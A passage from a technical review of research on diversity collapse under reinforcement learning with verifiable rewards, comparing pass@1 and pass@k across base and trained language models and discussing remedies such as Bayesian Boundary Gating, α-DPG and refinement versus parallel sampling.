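2. Training raises the log-probability of each correct sample by a similar amount. Method A gets five times as many of these increases, so its probability grows by a larger factor.
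3. In the next round, method A makes up a larger share of the correct samples, so it gets an even larger share of the increases.
4. After many rounds, nearly all the correct samples use method A.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a self-reinforcing cycle. The cycle doesn't lower coverage on this question, because the total probability of a right answer has gone up. Coverage on a whole test can fall only if the success rate falls on other questions. That can happen because the model answers every question with the same parameters, so a habit learned on one question carries over to others.

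For example, suppose a base model uses methods A and B equally often on two questions. On the first, A succeeds 80% of the time and B 20%. On the second, A never succeeds and B succeeds 10% of the time. Training then raises A's share to 95% on both questions:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| p on question 1 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| p on question 2 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| pass@1 | 0.275 | 0.388 |
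| pass@10 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| pass@256 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

The second question does little to prevent this. GRPO compares each sample with the average of its group. At p = 0.05, all eight samples fail 66% of the time, so none scores above the average and the question provides no training signal. The first question produces both right and wrong samples 99% of the time.

Fine-tuning on worked examples can also make a model's answers less diverse, even without rewards. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning*, found that pass@1 improved during such fine-tuning while pass@k quickly fell, and that later reinforcement learning did not restore pass@k. They attribute the drop to the model concentrating probability on one line of reasoning and one final answer per question, and propose interpolating between model weights as a remedy.

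### Base models overtake trained ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on six benchmarks. They also tested models on coding and on questions about images, and in those comparisons both models in each pair had already been fine-tuned.

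The trained models did better with one sample, but the base models overtook them as the number of samples, k, grew, usually once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics problems, the 32B base model led by about nine points at k = 128. On AIME 2024, even trained models that led by nearly 30 points with one sample eventually fell behind.

Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes solutions easier to find but does not create new ones, partly because the trained models' solutions were already fairly probable under the base models. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did add new ways of reasoning. An earlier result on temperature is consistent with their conclusion about RLVR. Qwen3-4B, with samples pooled across temperatures, solved as many AIME questions as a version with further reinforcement learning.

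Running both kinds of model at a temperature of 0.6 may have put the trained models at a disadvantage, because training usually makes a model's predictions more certain, so the same temperature gives less variety. Raising the trained models' temperature to match the base models' next-token entropy, as described earlier, narrowed the gap in coverage but didn't close it.

### Were the extra answers guesses?

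In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that coverage overstates base models' ability because it counts correct answers reached through unsound reasoning. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts a question as solved only if at least one of K samples has both a correct answer and correct reasoning.

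They had an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judge the traces and checked its reliability by hand. By this measure, a 32B Qwen model trained with RLVR did better than its base model at every K up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues, who counted only the final answer, had found that the base model overtook the same trained model.

Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding answers can improve reasoning. Suppose a sound trace leads to the right answer with probability a, an unsound one does so with a lower probability b, and a share s of traces are sound. GRPO gives each sample a score, called an advantage, that sets how strongly training raises or lowers its probability. With a large group of samples, the average advantages are

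sound traces: (1 − s)(a − b) / σ

unsound traces: −s(a − b) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With a = 0.9, b = 0.1 and s = 0.2, these are 1.46 and −0.36, so training favours sound reasoning on average even though it checks only the answer.

This argument is compatible with diversity collapse. It shows that sound traces gain probability as a group, but a rare sound method may still lose probability to a common one. It doesn't cover how training on one question affects answers to another. An unsound trace that happens to reach the right answer also gets a positive advantage.

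Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection about guessing and read the traces for the hardest questions that the models solved, those with an accuracy below 5%. On grade-school mathematics, the base model had at least one sound trace for 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for five of six questions, leaving out one ambiguous case, and the trained model for four of six. These checks are small, but they show that base models can reach hard answers by sound reasoning. The wider comparison by Wen and colleagues depends on the judge, which could create a false gap between the models if it rejected sound but untidy traces from the base model.

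Guessing therefore probably explains some of the base models' lead in mathematics, but not all of it. Formal proofs are a cleaner test because a proof checker rejects unsound steps. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B model to write proofs in Lean and found that the original model overtook the GRPO-trained version at only 16 samples.

Researchers still disagree about whether RLVR can also teach a model to solve new problems. Wen and colleagues state in a later version of their paper that it can. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that it can, by training the model on a curriculum.

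### Where diversity falls during training

RLVR is often the last of several training stages, so comparing a finished model with its base model doesn't show which stage reduced its output diversity. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the effect of each stage separately using 7B models from Olmo 3, a family whose developers released the intermediate versions and training data. They drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, from mathematics to story writing, and computed the average embedding distance between the final answers.

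The Think models learned from reasoning traces written by two other models. The Instruct models continued from the fine-tuned Think model, using examples from a wider range of sources. Both then went through preference training and RLVR. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives changes as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

| Models | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
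|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

Most of the diversity loss came before reinforcement learning. The training data seem to matter, because fine-tuning the narrowed Think model on broader data recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity. But the two series differ in more than the number of sources, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of that number.

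The 93% for RL-Zero may partly reflect how little training changed those models. With greedy decoding, they got 50–61% of the grade-school problems right, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. The fact that they stayed diverse therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning is harmless to diversity.

Some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct outputs, 57–64% of the decline remained in mathematics, but less than 10% on HumanEval. Neither figure measures variety in solution methods, because the researchers removed the reasoning traces before comparing outputs.

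The HumanEval results also show that higher accuracy on a single attempt doesn't always mean higher coverage. With one attempt, Think solved 87.7% of the problems and Instruct solved 81.2%. With 16 samples, Instruct solved 98.2% and Think solved 95.7%, a difference of about four problems.

Majority voting raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 24 points for the base model but by only 0.4 points for Think, which was already right 93% of the time and had little room to improve. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to Think's nearly identical correct solutions, but variety among solutions with the same final answer doesn't affect a vote. A more informative comparison is between two models that were both right about 49% of the time on algebra problems. Voting added 15 points for the one with more varied correct outputs and seven for the other. The first model's wrong answers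 may also have been more scattered, which would help a vote by itself.

When the researchers made the Think models answer without writing a reasoning trace, accuracy fell but diversity did not recover. They cite work by Verine and colleagues showing that a higher temperature can't restore diversity lost in training.

### Overtraining on solved problems

Chen and colleagues attribute the fall in coverage under RLVR to training on problems the model already solves some of the time. Training typically draws eight samples per problem. If one of them is right, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and the estimated pass@256 is 1 − (7/8)^256, which is almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem can raise pass@1 but can barely raise pass@256, and it can still change how the model approaches other problems. They call this *overtraining* with respect to pass@256.

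In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on about 7,500 competition problems for 20 epochs (passes through the training set). The share of problems with seven or eight correct samples out of eight rose from 16% to 64%, so most of the training went to problems the model had nearly mastered. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

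A fall in total coverage can hide newly solved problems, because it equals the number of problems lost minus the number gained. Chen and colleagues tracked 976 test problems, of which the base model had solved 711 at least once in 256 samples. By the end of training, the model no longer solved 152 of these, but it did solve 38 of the other 265.

The losses are well supported, but few of the individual gains are. If training leaves a problem's success rate unchanged and the two sets of 256 samples contain one correct answer between them, that answer is equally likely to be in either set, so a single correct sample after training is weak evidence of a gain. Only 17 of the 38 gained problems had two or more correct samples, and only three had at least five. If the success rate were unchanged, five correct samples would all fall in the set sampled after training about 3% of the time. Of the 152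 lost problems, 32 had at least five correct samples before training.

Their main experiment tests the explanation more strongly. They trained only on problems with no correct sample among the eight, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Training only on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256, and the decline grew with the number of successes.

A group of samples with no correct answers can still provide a training signal if the algorithm penalises every wrong answer. The penalties move probability away from the model's usual mistakes, which can make a right answer more likely. Plain GRPO gets no signal from such a group, because it compares each sample's reward with the group's average, and every reward equals that average.

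The result doesn't prove that the model solved problems the base model can't, because a model can fail eight times on a problem it sometimes solves. In the two-question example, the question with p = 0.05 produces eight failures about two times in three, yet 256 samples are almost certain to solve it. Training on groups of eight failures may mainly make rare solutions more common, which would still be useful to anyone who draws many samples.

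Chen and colleagues turned the idea into a method called Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG). It weights each problem by the expected gain in coverage from a small rise in p, calculated by averaging the slope k(1−p)^(k−1) over the values of p that are plausible given the number of correct samples. With k = 16, problems with zero, one, two and three correct samples out of eight have relative weights of 67%, 23%, 7% and 2%, and the method skips problems with four or more.

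BBG builds on W-RF, a method that puts more emphasis on penalising wrong samples than on rewarding right ones. Each cell gives pass@1 and pass@256 in percent:

| Test | Base model | W-RF, 20 epochs | W-RF, 5 epochs | BBG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 / 96.2 | 76.5 / 94.4 | 74.0 / 96.6 | 75.6 / 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 / 78.5 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 37.1 / 78.5 |
| MinervaMath | 24.4 / 80.9 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 36.0 / 79.4 | 37.1 / 81.1 |
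| AIME 2025 | 7.4 / 53.3 | 9.7 / 53.3 | 9.1 / 53.3 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

BBG kept most of the gain in pass@1 and avoided the loss in pass@256. It did not clearly raise coverage above the base model's, since the only large increase was on AIME and amounted to three questions. Stopping training after five epochs alone recovered much of the lost coverage. All figures are from single runs on one 7B model, and two reported sets of results for W-RF differ by up to about a point, so small differences in the table are weak evidence.

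### Training that keeps more solutions

Another remedy changes the training target. Kruszewski and colleagues start from the base model's probabilities, remove all the wrong solutions and rescale the rest. In the first example, method A had a probability of 0.10 and method B had 0.02, so their targets become 0.83 and 0.17. Plain RLVR has no such target, and a model that always uses A earns the same full reward as one that mixes both.

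A model can't match the target exactly, so the result depends on how training measures the distance from it. Two common measures are

reverse KL = Σ m(y) ln[m(y) / t(y)]

forward KL = Σ t(y) ln[t(y) / m(y)]

where m(y) is the trained model's probability of solution y and t(y) is the target's. A model that always uses A has a reverse KL of only 0.18 but an infinite forward KL, because it never produces B. A model that uses A with probability 0.75 and B with 0.15, and is wrong the other 10% of the time, has a forward KL of 0.11 but an infinite reverse KL, because the target allows no wrong solutions. Reverse KL therefore tolerates missing solutions, while forward KL tolerates mistakes. Kruszewski and colleagues argue that RLVR with a penalty for moving away from the base model minimises a reverse KL, which explains its loss of diversity. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective protects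 diversity.

α-DPG uses a family of divergences that runs from forward KL at α = 0 to reverse KL at α = 1. The experiments used about 10,000 Lean problems for training and 200 others for testing, with 256 samples per test problem. At α = 0.25, the model had the highest pass@256 of all the methods compared and a considerably higher pass@1 than the starting model. At α = 0.999, pass@1 was about as high as with GRPO, and coverage was generally higher. No setting was best on both measures, so α should be chosen for the number of samples users will draw. The evidence covers one model and one kind of task.

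The comparison also included a method that trains for pass@k directly. It rewards each sample for how much it raises the chance that a group contains at least one right answer, so it puts less weight on problems the model already solves often. This method raised pass@256 but left pass@1 largely unchanged, and α-DPG at α = 0.25 did better on both. Training for coverage can give up much of the accuracy that RLVR would normally add.

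Training for pass@k can also fail when the training labels are unreliable. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained models without an answer key, treating the majority vote as the correct answer. Training for pass@k puts the most weight on questions with little agreement, where the majority vote is most often wrong. In their tests, coverage fell as training went on.

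The method has the model check the leading candidate answers when agreement is low. When agreement is high, it accepts the majority answer and gives a bonus to correct solutions of unusual length. Across six benchmarks, pass@1 was 9.8 points higher and pass@16 18.7 points higher than with ordinary training on majority votes. That ordinary training itself reduces coverage, so the gains don't show how much the model improved over its untrained version.

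### Parallel sampling or refinement?

If training leaves a model with few approaches to a problem, improving some of its attempts may work better than sampling more. Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Know Thy Reasoner* that which works better depends on how widely the model spreads its probability over approaches.

Their theory divides N samples into a share f for finding approaches and the rest for working within the best one. Let θ be the success rate of the best approach, p the average success rate, and R = ln(1−θ)/ln(1−p). Concentrating on the best approach gives at least as much coverage as independent sampling if

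f ≤ 1 − 1/R

With θ = 0.4, p = 0.2 and 16 samples, up to nine samples can be used for exploration. If a quarter of the model's samples use the best approach, eight samples have a 90% chance of including it, so refinement can be worthwhile. If only a tenth do, the same chance requires 22 samples, more than the 16 available. This calculation assumes that the system recognises the best approach when it appears.

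Choraria and colleagues tested eight models on 1,024 very hard mathematics problems. Parallel sampling drew 16 independent solutions. Both refinement methods chose six varied openings from 32 and spent the remaining budget on revising failed attempts. One branched at tokens where the model was uncertain, and the other had the model criticise its attempt and try again. The table gives pass@16 in percent:

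| Model | Parallel sampling | Branching | Self-criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 90.0 | 63.8 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, instruct | 91.2 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, RLVR | 68.9 | 74.7 | 73.7 |
| OLMo-3 7B, base | 85.1 | 90.7 | 88.3 |
| OLMo-3 7B, instruct | 68.0 | 81.5 | 80.9 |
| OLMo-3 7B, RLVR | 72.0 | 83.0 | 78.1 |
| Nemotron-3 30B, base | 92.8 | 77.3 | 83.2 |
| Nemotron-3 30B, instruct | 49.9 | 64.4 | 69.4 |

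Refinement did better for all five post-trained models and much worse for two of the three base models, which broadly fits the claim. But the OLMo base model also gained, and the Qwen instruct model gained less than a point.

Direct measurements of diversity fit the theory less well. Each base model had a higher Vendi Score, meaning more diversity, than its instruct version. The difference was smallest for Qwen, yet refinement hurt the Qwen base model most. The Qwen RLVR model was more diverse than the instruct model but gained more from refinement, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. These scores are based on wording and embeddings, so they may not reflect the number of different approaches.

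Coverage under parallel sampling predicts the results at least as well. All five models with coverage below 86%, including the OLMo base model, gained from both refinement methods. The three with coverage of 90% or more gained almost nothing or lost a lot. Those models had little room to improve and could easily lose solutions when the method restricted them to six openings.

Token limits also affected the comparison. The post-trained Nemotron model often ran out of tokens, which Choraria and colleagues say explains both its low starting score and its large gain. Refinement began only after an attempt had failed, so the system had to know which answers were wrong. The results therefore apply most directly to tasks with a reliable verifier.

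The experiment is better evidence for testing both strategies on a given model than for choosing one from a diversity score. Choraria and colleagues note that changing the prompt substantially altered how well refinement worked. They also tried branching while training a 1.7B Qwen model. The best validation accuracy fell from 27% to 16% when training started from the base model, and from 61% to 59% when it started from the post-trained model, although they had not tuned branching for training.
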